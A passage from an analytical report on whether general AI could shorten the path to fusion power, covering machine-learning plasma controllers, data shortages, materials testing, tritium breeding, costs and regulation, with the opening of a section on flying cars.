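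Neither comparison includes the computing needed to make the surrogate. If the training takes 10,000 runs of the slow code, the surrogate saves no computing until someone needs more than 10,000 answers. A controller that needs an answer every 20 milliseconds reaches that number after 200 seconds of plasma, but a physicist with a single question would save nothing by training a surrogate. Griffin and colleagues found that most scientists run simulations to answer a single narrow question, so they rarely produce the broad sets of runs that a surrogate needs. Many codes also have adjustable settings that take experience to choose well.

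The top of Gibbs's range matters less than it may seem. A three-month simulation would take about two hours at a thousandfold speed-up and eight seconds at a millionfold one. As the speed-up formula implies, the difference is negligible for a team that then waits a year for time on a tokamak. It is decisive for a controller, which can't use an answer that arrives two hours late.

### Training a controller in simulation

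Researchers can also use a simulator to train the controller. Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, did this for TCV with reinforcement learning. In this method, a program tries actions, receives a score for the results and gradually chooses high-scoring actions more often. The actions were voltages on TCV's 19 control coils, and the score measured how closely the simulated plasma matched the position, current and shape the physicists wanted. The team ran 5,000 simulators in parallel, and training usually took one to three days.

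The simulator needed little enough computation for this because it left a lot out. It modeled the plasma's shape and total current but not how heat moved inside it. To make up for the gaps, the team varied uncertain properties, such as the plasma's pressure and resistance, between simulated runs, so that only a controller that worked across the whole range would score well. They also penalized the controller for entering conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. Then they ran the finished network on the real machine without further training.

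In the basic test, the network took over from a conventional controller after 0.09 seconds. It raised the plasma's current, stretched the plasma, moved it 10 centimetres vertically and wound it down safely. The typical errors were 0.62 kiloamperes in the current and 0.75 centimetres in the position of the plasma's edge, within the team's goals of 5 kiloamperes and 2 centimetres. Other networks trained the same way produced several harder shapes, and one kept two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the test.

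Degrave and colleagues concede that existing methods could probably have held the twin plasmas too, but only after a lot of engineering work. The clearest gain was therefore faster design, since a physicist could specify a new shape and have a controller for it within days. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) describes the later use of this approach on a larger machine.

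### Steering away from a tear

A controller that maintains the plasma's outline may not stop the plasma from tearing inside, and the TCV simulator left out most of the interior. Codes that calculate tearing are far too slow to use during a shot. Seo and colleagues instead used records of past experiments at DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States, to train a network to predict the plasma's pressure and its probability of tearing 25 milliseconds ahead. They then used this network as a simulated environment to train a controller, which could change the power of the particle beams that heat the plasma and the shape of the plasma's upper part.

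Higher pressure means more fusion, but it also tends to bring on tearing. The score had to balance the two. With *T* for the predicted probability of tearing and *k* for a threshold that the team chose beforehand, it was:

Reward = normalized pressure, if *T* is below *k*

Reward = *k* − *T*, otherwise

If *k* is 0.5, for example, a plasma with a predicted probability of 0.8 scores −0.3 no matter how high its pressure is. Training therefore favours commands that raise the pressure only as far as the threshold allows.

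The team tested the controller under conditions like those planned for ITER. A comparison plasma under conventional control developed a tearing instability at 2.6 seconds and disrupted at 3.1. With the AI controller and a threshold of 0.5, the plasma lasted to the planned end of its main phase. With a threshold of 0.7 it also lasted, but its predicted risk was high for much of the time. With the most cautious threshold, 0.2, a large instability appeared at 5.5 seconds and the plasma disrupted. The prediction network had predicted the instability 300 milliseconds ahead, and the controller called for less beam power, but the power was already at the minimum the operators had set.

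When it announced the result, Princeton Engineering (2024) described a warning of up to 300 milliseconds as plenty of time for the controller to avoid a tear. But Seo and colleagues report the 300-millisecond warning for the plasma that the controller failed to save, and a warning helps only if the controller can still adjust something.

The evidence is encouraging but thin, and Seo and colleagues call their study a proof of concept. They describe four plasmas under AI control, two of which disrupted, one of them after an unrelated fault in the control of the plasma current. All but one of the session's earlier plasmas also disrupted, but some of the earlier plasmas tore before the AI controller had taken over, so the comparison is weaker than a randomized test. The team also tried the controller on 1,000 samples from past experiments, and it reduced the predicted risk of tearing in 98.6%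 of the unstable cases. But the predictions came from the same network used to train the controller, so the figure mainly shows that the training worked.

### Making the controllers work together

Most AI controllers for tokamaks have been one-off demonstrations. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues, 2025) describes PACMAN (Prediction And Control using MAchiNe learning), a common system for running these controllers. The work has since appeared in the journal *Nuclear Fusion*, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026).

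PACMAN gathers the sensor readings, checks them for errors, runs AI models on them, and passes the results to controllers that choose commands. It then checks the commands against safety limits before sending them. The models can't exchange information with one another, and neither can the controllers, so researchers can add a new model or controller without disrupting the others. If two controllers send conflicting commands to the same device, PACMAN sends neither. A controller issues no command when its sensor data are faulty, although Rothstein and colleagues acknowledge that doing nothing can sometimes be more dangerous than a bad command.

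They report five experiments on DIII-D:

| Task | What the system adjusted | Running time of the AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Follow a pressure target and create an insulating layer inside the plasma | Particle beams and microwave heating | 0.8 milliseconds |
| Avoid tearing | Aim of the microwave beams | 0.6 milliseconds |
| Predict bursts from the plasma's edge | Nothing directly; another controller received the forecast | 0.2 milliseconds |
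| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Particle beams | 0.65 milliseconds |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Particle beams, microwave heating and gas | 15 milliseconds |

The tearing controller combines a learned prediction with a simple rule. When the predicted probability of tearing passes 10%, one microwave source turns towards the surface where the tear would form. A second joins it at 20%, and so on. The prediction comes about 200 milliseconds ahead (Hale, 2026, *AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion*).

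Rothstein and colleagues call the five experiments successful but leave most of the detailed results to separate papers, so their paper is better evidence that varied models can run in one system than that the models reliably save plasmas. PACMAN is also too slow for the quickest failures, because its full cycle typically takes 20 milliseconds and a vertical drift can lead to a disruption in under a millisecond.

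Rothstein told Hale that building PACMAN and installing the first model took months, but installing the second took a couple of days. This may be the most useful detail for judging the pace of research, because a team can now try a model one week and a retrained version the next. The tokamak itself works no faster, but the team can get through more rounds of testing in the same experimental campaign.

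### Digital twins of unfinished machines

Some laboratories want to do more of the testing in software by building a digital twin, a computer model of a particular machine that its operators keep correcting with measurements. One such twin is part of STELLAR-AI, a computing platform for fusion research. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory leads the project, and its partners include other national laboratories, universities and technology companies, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL-led STELLAR-AI to advance fusion research* (2026). The project belongs to the Genesis Mission, a US government programme to speed up science with AI. The laboratory's head of computational sciences told The Daily Princetonian (2026) that he expected STELLAR-AI to launch fully in 2027.

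Innovation News Network's *PPPL's STELLAR-AI project fast-tracks fusion energy research with AI supercomputing* describes two uses for STELLAR-AI. Scientists will test control strategies on a digital twin of NSTX-U, the laboratory's own tokamak, before risking them on the real machine. They will also search for better designs for stellarators, which hold plasma in a twisted magnetic field. This search can take years because there are so many possible designs. It is almost entirely calculation, so faster computing should shorten it nearly in proportion.

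The digital twin of NSTX-U is harder to correct, because operators will have no new plasma measurements until the machine runs. The machine was still missing a central part, a magnet bundle. Nuclear News' *NSTX-U magnet bundle is delivered to PPPL and prepared for installation* covers its arrival.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems faces the same difficulty with SPARC, the test machine it is building. The company, Nvidia and Siemens unveiled a digital twin of SPARC at the CES trade show in January 2026, as Blum reported. The twin draws on the designs and assembly records that Commonwealth keeps in Siemens software, according to World Nuclear News' *CFS accelerates commercial fusion with Siemens, NVIDIA*. Commonwealth told Nuclear News that it wants to use the twin to run simulations, test hypotheses and compare the machine's results with predictions (*CFS working with NVIDIA, Siemens on SPARC digital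 twin*, 2026).

Mumgaard went further in Enlit World's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems partners on SPARC digital twin*, saying the company will "compress years of manual experimentation into weeks of virtual optimisation". No SPARC experiment could have tested that claim when he made it. It may well prove true where engineers already trust the physics, such as in choosing which coil settings to try first. But if SPARC's plasma behaves in a way the software doesn't model, engineers will only find out by running the real machine.

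### Where the data run short

Griffin and colleagues interviewed 25 experts about what holds AI back in magnetic fusion, and the answers were mostly about data. Most researchers run their experiments at only about ten leading facilities. These produce plenty of raw data, but few people have the time and skill to clean it, label events such as disruptions and check the result. Well-validated datasets may contain only a few hundred or a few thousand shots. At five seconds each, a thousand shots add up to less than an hour and a half of plasma.

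The shots also tend to cluster in a narrow range of conditions, because experiments are expensive and physicists have good reason to choose ones that won't fail. This leaves few examples from near the limits, which are the ones most needed to train a disruption predictor. Degrave and colleagues similarly doubted that past experiments on TCV were varied enough to train on, and for a completely new plasma shape there might be no examples at all.

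Much of the existing data belongs to several bodies at once. Euratom, the European nuclear research community, funded the Joint European Torus, the EUROfusion network managed its science, and the UK Atomic Energy Authority ran the machine. Releasing its data may require all three to agree, and one expert called the archive a "stranded asset". Data policies can differ even between successive machines. The funder of Britain's MAST tokamak has strong open-data rules, but the ministry that funds its successor, MAST-U, does not have the same rules. Many companies keep their data private, and scientists often withhold new results until they have published them.

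Physicists want databases that cover several machines so that a model can work on more than one, but it isn't certain how much pooling the data would help. In his thesis defence, Abbate (2024) reported that adding data from a German tokamak did not improve predictions of the next shot on DIII-D. That was one test, and newer methods may do better, but tokamaks differ in size, wall material and instruments, so data from one may do little to help a model predict another.

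Google DeepMind, which published the study by Griffin and colleagues, has an interest in its conclusions. The company has a fusion team, and the study recommends that governments and charities pay to clean and open data that companies like DeepMind could use to train models. Griffin and colleagues also thank Federico Felici and Brendan Tracey, who worked on the TCV experiments, for their help. Still, people outside DeepMind describe the same problem. Simon McIntosh of ITER said at the April workshop that using the Joint European Torus's old records requires "data archaeology", because the machine changed many times over four decades and its archives predate modern AI.

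### What a general AI could change by itself

The shortage of programmers and data specialists is the limit that a general AI would most directly remove. It could label shots, rewrite old simulation codes, produce the training runs for surrogates and read decades of logbooks. ITER staff already use AI agents to trace old files and reconstruct how past machines operated. But some knowledge exists only in people's heads, and McIntosh wants to verify the data soon because the scientists who know it are nearing retirement.

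A general AI might also improve the theory. Unlike the particle physicists in Kelly's example, plasma physicists already know the basic laws of electricity, magnetism and motion that their particles obey. They struggle to calculate the consequences, from the rapid motion of single electrons to the slow evolution of the whole plasma. Much of that work is mathematics and programming, so a general AI could plausibly find approximations good enough to replace some experiments. Physicists would still need other experiments to check the approximations. Griffin and colleagues note that when a simulation and an experiment disagree today, it is often unclear which is wrong.

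The experts interviewed also disagreed about how much understanding fusion needs. Some would rather use AI to get machines working with noisy, imperfect data than wait for a complete theory. The DIII-D controller is an example, since its prediction network estimates the probability of tearing without identifying a cause. However, nobody can be sure its predictions will hold on a very different machine.

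Data ownership would be harder for AI to overcome. An AI could draft a data agreement in minutes and suggest an answer to every objection, but the owners would still have to sign it. Nothing physical would stop them from signing this month, so the delay could be short if they wanted. Griffin and colleagues propose opening at least 30% of the Joint European Torus's experimental data by 2028, which suggests that they expect the process to take a couple of years.

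More thinking would not add to the ten leading facilities either, though it could get more out of them. It could help physicists pick more informative shots, and a controller that reliably backs away from a limit would let them work closer to it. Someone would still have to accept the risk to the machine. The problem is worst for the largest tokamaks, such as ITER, which can't collect hundreds of disruptions as training examples if a few could ruin its inner surfaces.

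The largest gap in the data is for plasmas heated mostly by their own fusion, which no tokamak has yet held. When deuterium and tritium fuse, the resulting helium nucleus carries about a fifth of the energy and leaves it in the plasma. At ITER's target of 500 megawatts of fusion power, helium would supply about 100 megawatts of heat, twice the 50 megawatts from outside. The DIII-D controller relied heavily on adjusting outside heating, which in ITER would be only a third of the total. The other two thirds would vary with the state of the plasma.

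ITER plans to train what McIntosh calls a world model on data from existing tokamaks, so that operators can simulate a shot before they run it. He expects measurements from the first day of operation to improve the predictions for the second. A general AI might well predict the first day's shots much better than anyone could today, and learn more from each shot afterwards. But people would first have to finish building a machine that can hold such a plasma.

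## Fusion: from a working plasma to a power station

Two machines under construction, SPARC in Massachusetts and ITER in France, should hold such a plasma and reach a Q of about 10, counting only the heat that enters the plasma as input. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap* (2026), a plant that sends 50 megawatts to the grid will probably need a Q above 10, and a plant of about 300 megawatts may need 25 or more. So even if both machines work as planned, a large plant may need a better plasma than either is expected to produce.

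A power station will also need equipment that SPARC and ITER lack. Neither machine will generate electricity or make its own fuel, and their walls will receive far fewer neutrons than those of a plant that runs all year.

### Where the projects stand

| Project | Status in late 2026 | Earlier target | Target now |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPARC, a private test tokamak in the US | Nearly complete | Completion in 2025 | Switch-on in 2027 |
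| ITER, an international tokamak in France | Seven of nine vessel modules in place | First experiments in the mid-2010s, later 2025 | First experiments in 2034, deuterium–tritium plasmas in 2039 |
| Polaris, Helion's prototype in the US | Net electricity not yet shown | Net electricity in 2024 | Some electricity from fusion |
| Orion, Helion's first power plant | Licensed and under construction | Electricity by 2028 | "Initial operations" in 2028, full power in 2029 or 2030 at the earliest |
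| National Ignition Facility, a US laser laboratory | Record Q of about 4.1 | Q above 1 by 2012 | Reached in 2022 |
| STEP, Britain's prototype power plant | In design | About 2040 | About 2040 |

SPARC has slipped by about two years since 2021, based on the new date that Brandon Sorbom, the chief science officer of Commonwealth Fusion Systems, gave in Khaleej Times' *US fusion firm orders record 10,000km of superconducting tape from Japan’s Fujikura* (2026). The company still expects to connect ARC, its first power plant, to the grid in the early 2030s, which leaves its engineers less time to learn from SPARC before they finish ARC.

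ITER has slipped much further, by about 18 years in total according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*, and faulty parts caused much of the latest postponement. In 2021 engineers found leaks in the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the very cold magnets. Chlorine left over from silver plating, together with stresses from bending and welding, had cracked the cooling pipes. ITER decided to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lifted out a module already in place. The delay added about €5 billion to the cost. A better theory of plasma would not have prevented the delay, but better inspection might have, and AI could plausibly help with inspection.

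Assembly of ITER has recently gone faster than planned. Workers installed the sixth module in July 2026, almost six months early (World Nuclear News, *In pictures*, 2026). Europe finished its last section of the vessel by October (World Nuclear News, *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector*, 2026). In late November, a crew lowered the seventh module between two others with less than five centimetres to spare on each side (Voltgrid News, *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift*).

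The last module should now go in around the middle of 2027 instead of that December. But 24tv.ua's *Ключевую деталь термоядерного реактора ITER собирали 16 лет, но теперь она прибыла* still puts the first hydrogen and deuterium plasmas in 2034, full magnetic energy in 2036, and deuterium–tritium operation in 2039, four years later than the 2016 plan. Years of welding and installation remain, so the six-month gain could easily be lost.

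Helion Energy, a company in Washington state, has changed its goals as well as its dates. Neuhauser (2026), in *Helion's shifts goalpost on fusion energy*, reports that Helion once expected its Polaris machine to produce net electricity, or more than it consumes, as soon as 2024. The company now aims only to demonstrate electricity from fusion, which it could do by converting a little fusion energy while drawing much more from the grid. Helion says the industry never defined net electricity well, but the term is common and its meaning is fairly plain. The company has also dropped its prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. An executive said in the summer that Orion would "in no universe" reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028.

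Some physicists doubt that Helion's method can work at all. Timothée Nicolas calculated that a machine like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to make up for its losses. The design also requires the fuel's nuclei to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and Karl Lackner found that they probably can't. Helion replies that it can recover electrical energy more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and can do so before the nuclei cool. Measurements from Polaris could largely settle the dispute, but Neuhauser notes that Helion shares much less of its research than its competitors do.

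The National Ignition Facility has achieved the highest energy gain so far. The U.S. Department of Energy counts eight successful ignition experiments there, and the record shot released 8.6 megajoules from 2.08 megajoules of laser light, a gain of about 4.1. For a power plant, the department wants the laser's efficiency multiplied by the gain to be about 10. A laser that turned a tenth of its electricity into light would therefore need a gain of 100, about 24 times the record. The laser would also have to fire about ten times a second.

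Britain's STEP (Spherical Tokamak for Energy Production) is planned for the site of a former coal power station at West Burton in Nottinghamshire. Its target date has stayed at about 2040 since the government first funded the design in 2019, but the project has not yet reached the stage at which ITER's troubles began.

### Getting the heat out

The neutrons carry about four fifths of the fusion energy, and because they have no electric charge, the magnets can't hold them. They pass through the inner wall and stop in the blanket, a thick layer around the plasma. A coolant carries the heat from there to a turbine, much as in any other thermal power station. According to the U.S. Department of Energy, nobody has yet built and validated a fusion blanket.

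The rest of the energy heats the plasma and must eventually leave it, along with the helium that fusion produces. Most of this heat flows along the edge of the plasma to the divertor, a set of armoured plates that serves as the machine's exhaust. In a compact tokamak, the heat flow could exceed 10 gigawatts per square metre if nothing weakened it. Engineers can spread it over a larger surface, or add a gas that radiates much of the heat away before it reaches the plates. Even then, the plates must withstand 10 to 20 megawatts per square metre, between a sixth and a third of the heat flux at the surface of the sun.

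The department's roadmap does not describe any divertor design as validated for a pilot plant. Divertor research combines the control problems from the previous section with materials problems, because the gas that protects the plates can also cool the plasma. A general AI could search for a good compromise in simulation, but a team would still need to test the resulting design for a long time in a real machine, since the plates wear away gradually.

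Helion hopes to generate electricity without a turbine. Its machine fires two rings of plasma at each other and compresses them with magnets, as Fakti.bg's *The construction of the worlds first fusion power plant* explains. When fusion heats the plasma, it expands and pushes against the magnetic field, and the changing field drives a current directly in the surrounding coils. This would remove a large and expensive part of the plant, if the plasma stays hot long enough to push against the field.

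### Testing a wall against neutrons

A fusion neutron carries about 14 million electronvolts, several times the energy of a typical neutron from a fission reactor. It knocks atoms in the reactor's steel out of place. It can also turn atoms into other elements and leave hydrogen and helium inside the steel, which may then swell and become brittle. Materials scientists can test steel in fission reactors, but this produces much less helium for the same number of displaced atoms. The U.S. Department of Energy lists as an open question whether existing classes of material can survive the damage in a fusion power plant.

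Engineers often measure the dose in megawatt-years per square metre. If neutrons carrying one megawatt cross each square metre of wall for a year, the wall receives a dose of one. In 2021 the US National Academies recommended a test programme to find the limits of a leading family of steels beyond a dose of 5. The time this takes follows from a simple division:

Testing time = target dose / (dose rate × share of the time the source runs)

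Nobody has built a suitable fusion neutron source, so its designers can still choose its dose rate. The table uses the target dose of 5 with a range of illustrative rates, and assumes the source runs 70% of the time.

| Dose rate (megawatts per square metre) | Time to reach a dose of 5 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 14.3 years |
| 1 | 7.1 years |
| 2 | 3.6 years |
| 5 | 1.4 years |

ITER at full power would be near the top of the table, and it will run for only minutes at a time, so it can't do this job.

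Testing can't start until a source is available, and the department expects the United States to have access to one in five to ten years. If it delivered two megawatts per square metre, the first steel would reach the target dose between about 2035 and 2040. If that steel failed and nobody had tested an alternative beside it, a second round of testing would take another 3.6 years.

A general AI could help a great deal in choosing samples. It might propose better alloys and arrange many small pieces in the source at once, so that one round replaced four. It might also find a cheaper design for the source. In the meantime, the department plans to combine computer models with tests in fission reactors and with proton beams. An AI could get more out of all of these, but researchers will still need fusion neutrons to check the models. Kelly raised the same difficulty about simulation in general.

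A more intense source would shorten each round, but too high a dose rate could change the result. Some of the displaced atoms move back into place between collisions, and at a higher dose rate they have less time to do so. Steel that receives ten years of dose in one year may therefore end up in a different state from steel in a real wall. Researchers would have to learn how to correct for this, probably by comparing fast and slow exposures.

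A first plant doesn't have to wait for the whole test, however. Its owner could open it with a wall that the engineers trust only for a short time, and replace the wall often. If the engineers trusted the steel up to a dose of 2 megawatt-years per square metre and the wall received two megawatts per square metre, the owner would have to replace it after a year at full power. The long tests matter more for finding out whether later plants can run cheaply.

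### Breeding enough tritium

Tritium is scarce because half of any stock decays within 12.3 years. The world's civilian supply is a few tens of kilograms, mostly from heavy-water fission reactors in Canada. This is little compared with what a power station would burn. A plant with one gigawatt of fusion power, running all year, would release 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. At Mumgaard and Schmidt's figure of 90,000 kilowatt-hours per gram, it would burn about 97 kilograms of fuel, including about 58 kilograms of tritium.

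The plant therefore has to make its own tritium. Its blanket contains lithium, and a neutron that strikes a lithium nucleus can split it into helium and tritium. Each fusion uses up one tritium nucleus and releases only one neutron, and some neutrons get lost in the structure. Designers make up the loss with materials such as beryllium or lead, which can release two neutrons when one strikes them. The breeding ratio is the number of tritium nuclei the plant makes for each one it burns.

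A ratio of 1 would not be enough, because tritium decays in storage and every new plant needs a starting stock. If *B* is the breeding ratio, a one-gigawatt plant adds to its store each year:

Surplus = (*B* − 1) × 58 kilograms − 5.5% of all the tritium it holds

The next table shows how long the plant takes to save enough fuel to start another like it, assuming it runs continuously and nothing leaks. The starting stocks of 3 and 10 kilograms are illustrative, and the plant keeps the same amount in its own fuel system.

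| Breeding ratio | Starting stock of 3 kg | Starting stock of 10 kg |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 9 years | Never |
| 1.02 | 3.3 years | About 50 years |
| 1.05 | 1.1 years | 4.9 years |
| 1.10 | 0.5 years | 2.0 years |

At a ratio of 1.01 and a stock of 10 kilograms, decay nearly cancels the surplus and the store never grows large enough. Going from one plant to about a thousand takes ten doublings. If tritium were the only limit, a ratio of 1.05 would allow this in 11 years with the smaller stock and 49 years with the larger.

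The size of the stock depends largely on the plant's design. Only a small part of the fuel burns each time it passes through the plasma, and the plant has to pump out the rest, clean it and send it back. The faster it does so, the less tritium it needs to hold. The U.S. Department of Energy mentions that plants could save time by returning hydrogen directly to the plasma without separating its isotopes. Better engineering could thus remove decades of waiting, even though tritium's half-life is fixed. This is probably the best example in fusion of a delay that intelligence could shorten.

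The designs still need testing with real tritium and neutrons. Nuclear News (2026) reports that construction has begun on UNITY-2, a test site for the fuel cycle at Chalk River in Ontario, and that Oak Ridge National Laboratory is planning a blanket test facility with the Japanese company Kyoto Fusioneering. The US Energy Department says its own large facility, which would combine a blanket and a fuel cycle, is five to ten years away.

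The first few plants could start on existing tritium, so the rate of doubling matters mainly for wide use. But even the first plant has to breed nearly all the tritium it burns, because at 58 kilograms a year it would otherwise use up the world's civilian supply within months.

### Repairs and the price of electricity

Neutrons make the inside of the machine radioactive, so people can't go in to repair it. Operators have to work from outside with robots or mechanical arms, which is called remote handling. Operators of the Joint European Torus have done this since the 1990s, but it was an experiment and could stop for months, whereas a power station loses money whenever it stops.

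If a wall lasts two and a half years and takes six months to replace, the plant can run 83% of the time, provided nothing else breaks. If the wall lasts only one year, that falls to 67%.

Downtime raises the price of the electricity, because fusion fuel costs very little and most of the expense is in building the plant. Suppose a 300-megawatt plant costs $3 billion and its investors need 8% of that, or $240 million, each year. To pay them, the plant would have to charge about $110 per megawatt-hour if it ran 83% of the time, and about $137 if it ran 67% of the time. In the second case, it would also have to buy new walls more often. The $3 billion is an assumption, since nobody has built such a plant.

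People in the industry told the Financial Times that many of the companies' claims about their future prices are far too optimistic, according to a Romanian summary by Antena 3, *Miliarde de dolari pentru a prinde „Soarele într-o sticlă”*. Livermore has published a spreadsheet for estimating the costs of laser fusion plants, which should at least make the assumptions easier to compare.

A general AI could lower costs by simplifying the design or by operating the repair robots well. Better robot software might be among its quickest contributions, since engineers can practise on a full-size copy of the machine before anything is radioactive. If a wall has to be replaced after each year of operation, doing so in three months instead of six would raise the share of time the plant runs from 67% to 80%.

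### Who has to give permission

The United States regulates fusion machines much more lightly than fission reactors. A fusion plant has no chain reaction that could run away, and it doesn't use uranium or plutonium. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission therefore regulates fusion under its rules for by-product material, which also cover particle accelerators and hospitals. Congress confirmed this approach in the ADVANCE Act of 2024. In February 2026 the commission proposed detailed rules meant to fit many kinds of fusion machine. States that have an agreement with the commission can issue the licences.

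Helion has already used this system. In June 2026 Washington's Department of Health gave it a licence for radioactive materials and another for emissions into the air (Shanahan 2026, *US company gets approval to build the world’s first fusion power plant*). Together, the licences allow Helion to build Orion's generator building. The company also has an agreement to connect the plant to the local grid.

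Britain made a similar choice in the Energy Act 2023, which exempts fusion plants from the nuclear site licence that fission plants need. The Health and Safety Executive oversees the safety of workers and the public, and in England the Environment Agency controls radioactive waste and emissions. Developers will still need planning consent, which can take years for any large project.

At present, engineering holds fusion back more than regulation does. Helion has its main licences but has yet to show that its machine can produce net electricity. *DOE Roadmap Signals New Phase in Fusion Energy Development*, from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), likewise predicts that deployment will depend on engineering, materials, manufacturing and infrastructure. The U.S. Department of Energy also describes American fusion development as still "capital-constrained", despite record investment.

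ITER is a partial exception. France licenses it as a nuclear installation, and in 2022 the French regulator held up the welding of the vessel over questions about radiation shielding and the poor fit of the sectors. For a time, the need for approval limited how fast the project could proceed, partly because of an engineering fault.

Regulation could become more important later. Early plants may produce large amounts of radioactive scrap as they replace their walls, and regulators will want every gram of tritium accounted for. Regulators have not yet had to license hundreds of fusion plants. If AI sped up the engineering, licensing would take up a larger share of the remaining time.

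### The American roadmap and the Genesis Mission

The US Energy Department published its final fusion roadmap in June 2026, after consulting more than 800 scientists and engineers. It divides the work into the next two to three years, three to five years, and five to ten years. Private companies would build the test machines and the first plants, and the government would build shared facilities that no single company could justify. The roadmap aims for pilot plants and commercial fusion power in the mid-2030s. But the department's announcement, *Energy Department Releases Finalized Fusion Science and Technology Roadmap*, makes the timetable conditional on future partnerships and on money from Congress, and does not commit the department to any particular level of funding.

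Even on the planned schedule, the large facilities for testing materials and blankets would open five to ten years from now, when companies also want to be building and running their first plants. A company that opens a plant in the early 2030s will probably have to do so without their test results.

AI has a prominent place in the plan. The Genesis Mission, the government programme behind STELLAR-AI, published a list of 26 challenges in February 2026 that includes "Accelerating Delivery of Fusion Energy". The mission's general aim, as quoted by Nuclear News, is to double the productivity and impact of American research within a decade. Hassabis expects far more, a century of progress in a decade.

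The U.S. Department of Energy also reports that researchers at Livermore trained surrogate models of the plasma's edge that run up to 100 million times faster than the original calculations, cutting several hours to a fraction of a millisecond. Engineers designing a divertor can use these models to compare a huge number of shapes, but the models don't directly shorten the 3.6 years that a steel sample would spend in the neutron source.

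The department says AI could deliver breakthroughs in materials and the fuel cycle, "potentially solving the greatest challenges" of fusion. For materials this is still a hope, because the AI would have to learn from data on fusion neutrons, and little such data exists.

### A rough critical path

The steps below lead from the present to wide use. The classification is approximate, since every step includes some thinking.

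| Step | Main kind of work | What it waits for | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish SPARC | Building | Nothing | Until 2027 |
| Run SPARC at high gain | Testing | SPARC | Within 3–10 years |
| Complete the first plant's design | Thinking | Early SPARC results | Partly under way |
| License the plant and connect it to the grid | Permission | A fairly firm design | Can overlap with design |
| Build the first plant | Building | Design and licence | Several years |
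| Run it and learn what breaks | Testing | The first plant | Several years |
| Build a fusion neutron source | Building | Funding | 5–10 years |
| Expose wall materials | Testing | The neutron source | 3.6 years in the example |
| Build and test a blanket with its fuel cycle | Building and testing | Funding | 5–10 years for the facility |
| Design a plant that lasts longer and costs less | Thinking | Results from all the tests | Unknown |
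| Build many plants | Building and permission | The better design, and tritium | Decades at today's pace |

Only two of these steps consist mainly of thinking. General AI could make both very short, and it would also save time in the others, for example by catching a faulty weld or planning a better experiment.

The first plant depends on SPARC. If SPARC needed two years of experiments after 2027 and the plant then took five years to build, electricity would arrive in 2034. Starting construction during the experiments could bring that forward to about 2032. This is roughly how a plant could deliver electricity in the early 2030s, but the two and five years are assumptions and leave little room for setbacks.

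A cheap plant would take longer. If wall tests ended between 2035 and 2040 and construction took five years, the plant would be ready between 2040 and 2045. Starting the neutron source sooner would save the most time, but that depends mostly on someone agreeing to pay for it. An AI might argue persuasively for funding it, or find a design that costs half as much.

### What magnets and money have already shortened

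Optimists can reply that people have already greatly shortened parts of this path without general AI. Their best example is the high-temperature superconductor. Superconductors carry current without resistance, but older kinds stop working in very strong magnetic fields. Tapes made from high-temperature superconductors keep working in these fields, so engineers can build stronger magnets.

The fusion power from each cubic metre of plasma rises with the fourth power of the magnetic field's strength, provided the plasma's pressure stays in proportion to the field's pressure, so doubling the field gives sixteen times the power from the same volume. SPARC's plasma should therefore reach about the same Q as ITER's with roughly a fortieth of the volume, and a smaller machine is much quicker to build. Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects to switch on SPARC nine years after the company's founding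 in 2018. ITER's members expect their first experiments 28 years after signing their agreement in 2006. This comparison somewhat overstates SPARC's advantage, because the company could draw on decades of public research, including work for ITER.

This saving came from a better material and a design that used it, and it avoided years of construction. It supports the fast view's claim that problems of time and money are often design problems. A general AI might find other improvements as large. But even this shortcut depended on tape that manufacturers took many years to learn to make in long, reliable lengths.

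Private money has also shortened the path, because a company with enough of it can start the next step before the last one has finished. Fusion companies raised $3.8 billion in the first eight months of 2026, more than in any earlier full year, according to Antena 3. Commonwealth has ordered about twice as much superconducting tape for its ARC plants as SPARC contains, although SPARC has not yet run, and Khaleej Times reports that deliveries could begin within one to two years. The company has also announced five peer-reviewed papers on ARC's physics (Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026)). The early orders will have saved years if SPARC works as calculated, but otherwise some of the parts may be the wrong ones.

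Investors are also funding many designs, including tokamaks, stellarators and lasers. This improves the chance that one of them works, but it helps less with the problems they share. Nearly all the designs that burn deuterium and tritium need a wall that survives neutrons and a blanket that breeds tritium.

The new magnets make the wall problem harder. If the same fusion power passes through half the wall area, each square metre receives twice the dose, and the wall lasts half as long. The U.S. Department of Energy expects both leading compact tokamak designs to strain their wall materials, and suggests covering the wall with flowing liquid metal, which neutrons can't crack. Nobody has yet shown that this works at plant scale.

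Alain Bécoulet, ITER's chief scientist, says that no fusion plant will connect to a grid within five to ten years. His forecast is reasonable for a plant good enough that a utility would buy another, but it may be too pessimistic for a small first plant whose owner accepts frequent repairs and expensive electricity.

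## Flying cars: private aircraft and air taxis

Nobody has yet built a working fusion plant, but people have been flying cars, of a sort, for ninety years. In 1936 the test pilot James Ray landed an autogiro, a small aircraft with a freely spinning rotor, in a park in downtown Washington, folded its blades and drove it to the Commerce Department. Taylor's Aerocar received its certificate twenty years later. Something after the prototype stage must therefore have kept flying cars out of ordinary life, and people disagree about what it is.

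### Hall's explanation

J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who has also worked on nanotechnology, gave the best-known answer in his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, first published in 2018. Hall, who flies small aircraft, argues that engineers could have produced practical flying cars decades ago, and he blames regulation, lawsuits and a growing hostility to using energy.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve even small changes to a certified design, so for decades it was often cheaper for manufacturers to keep building old models with old engines. The family of someone who died in a thirty-year-old aircraft could also sue the company that built it, and manufacturers passed the cost of insuring against such lawsuits on to buyers of new aircraft. American companies shipped about 17,800 private and business aircraft in 1978 and only 928 in 1994.

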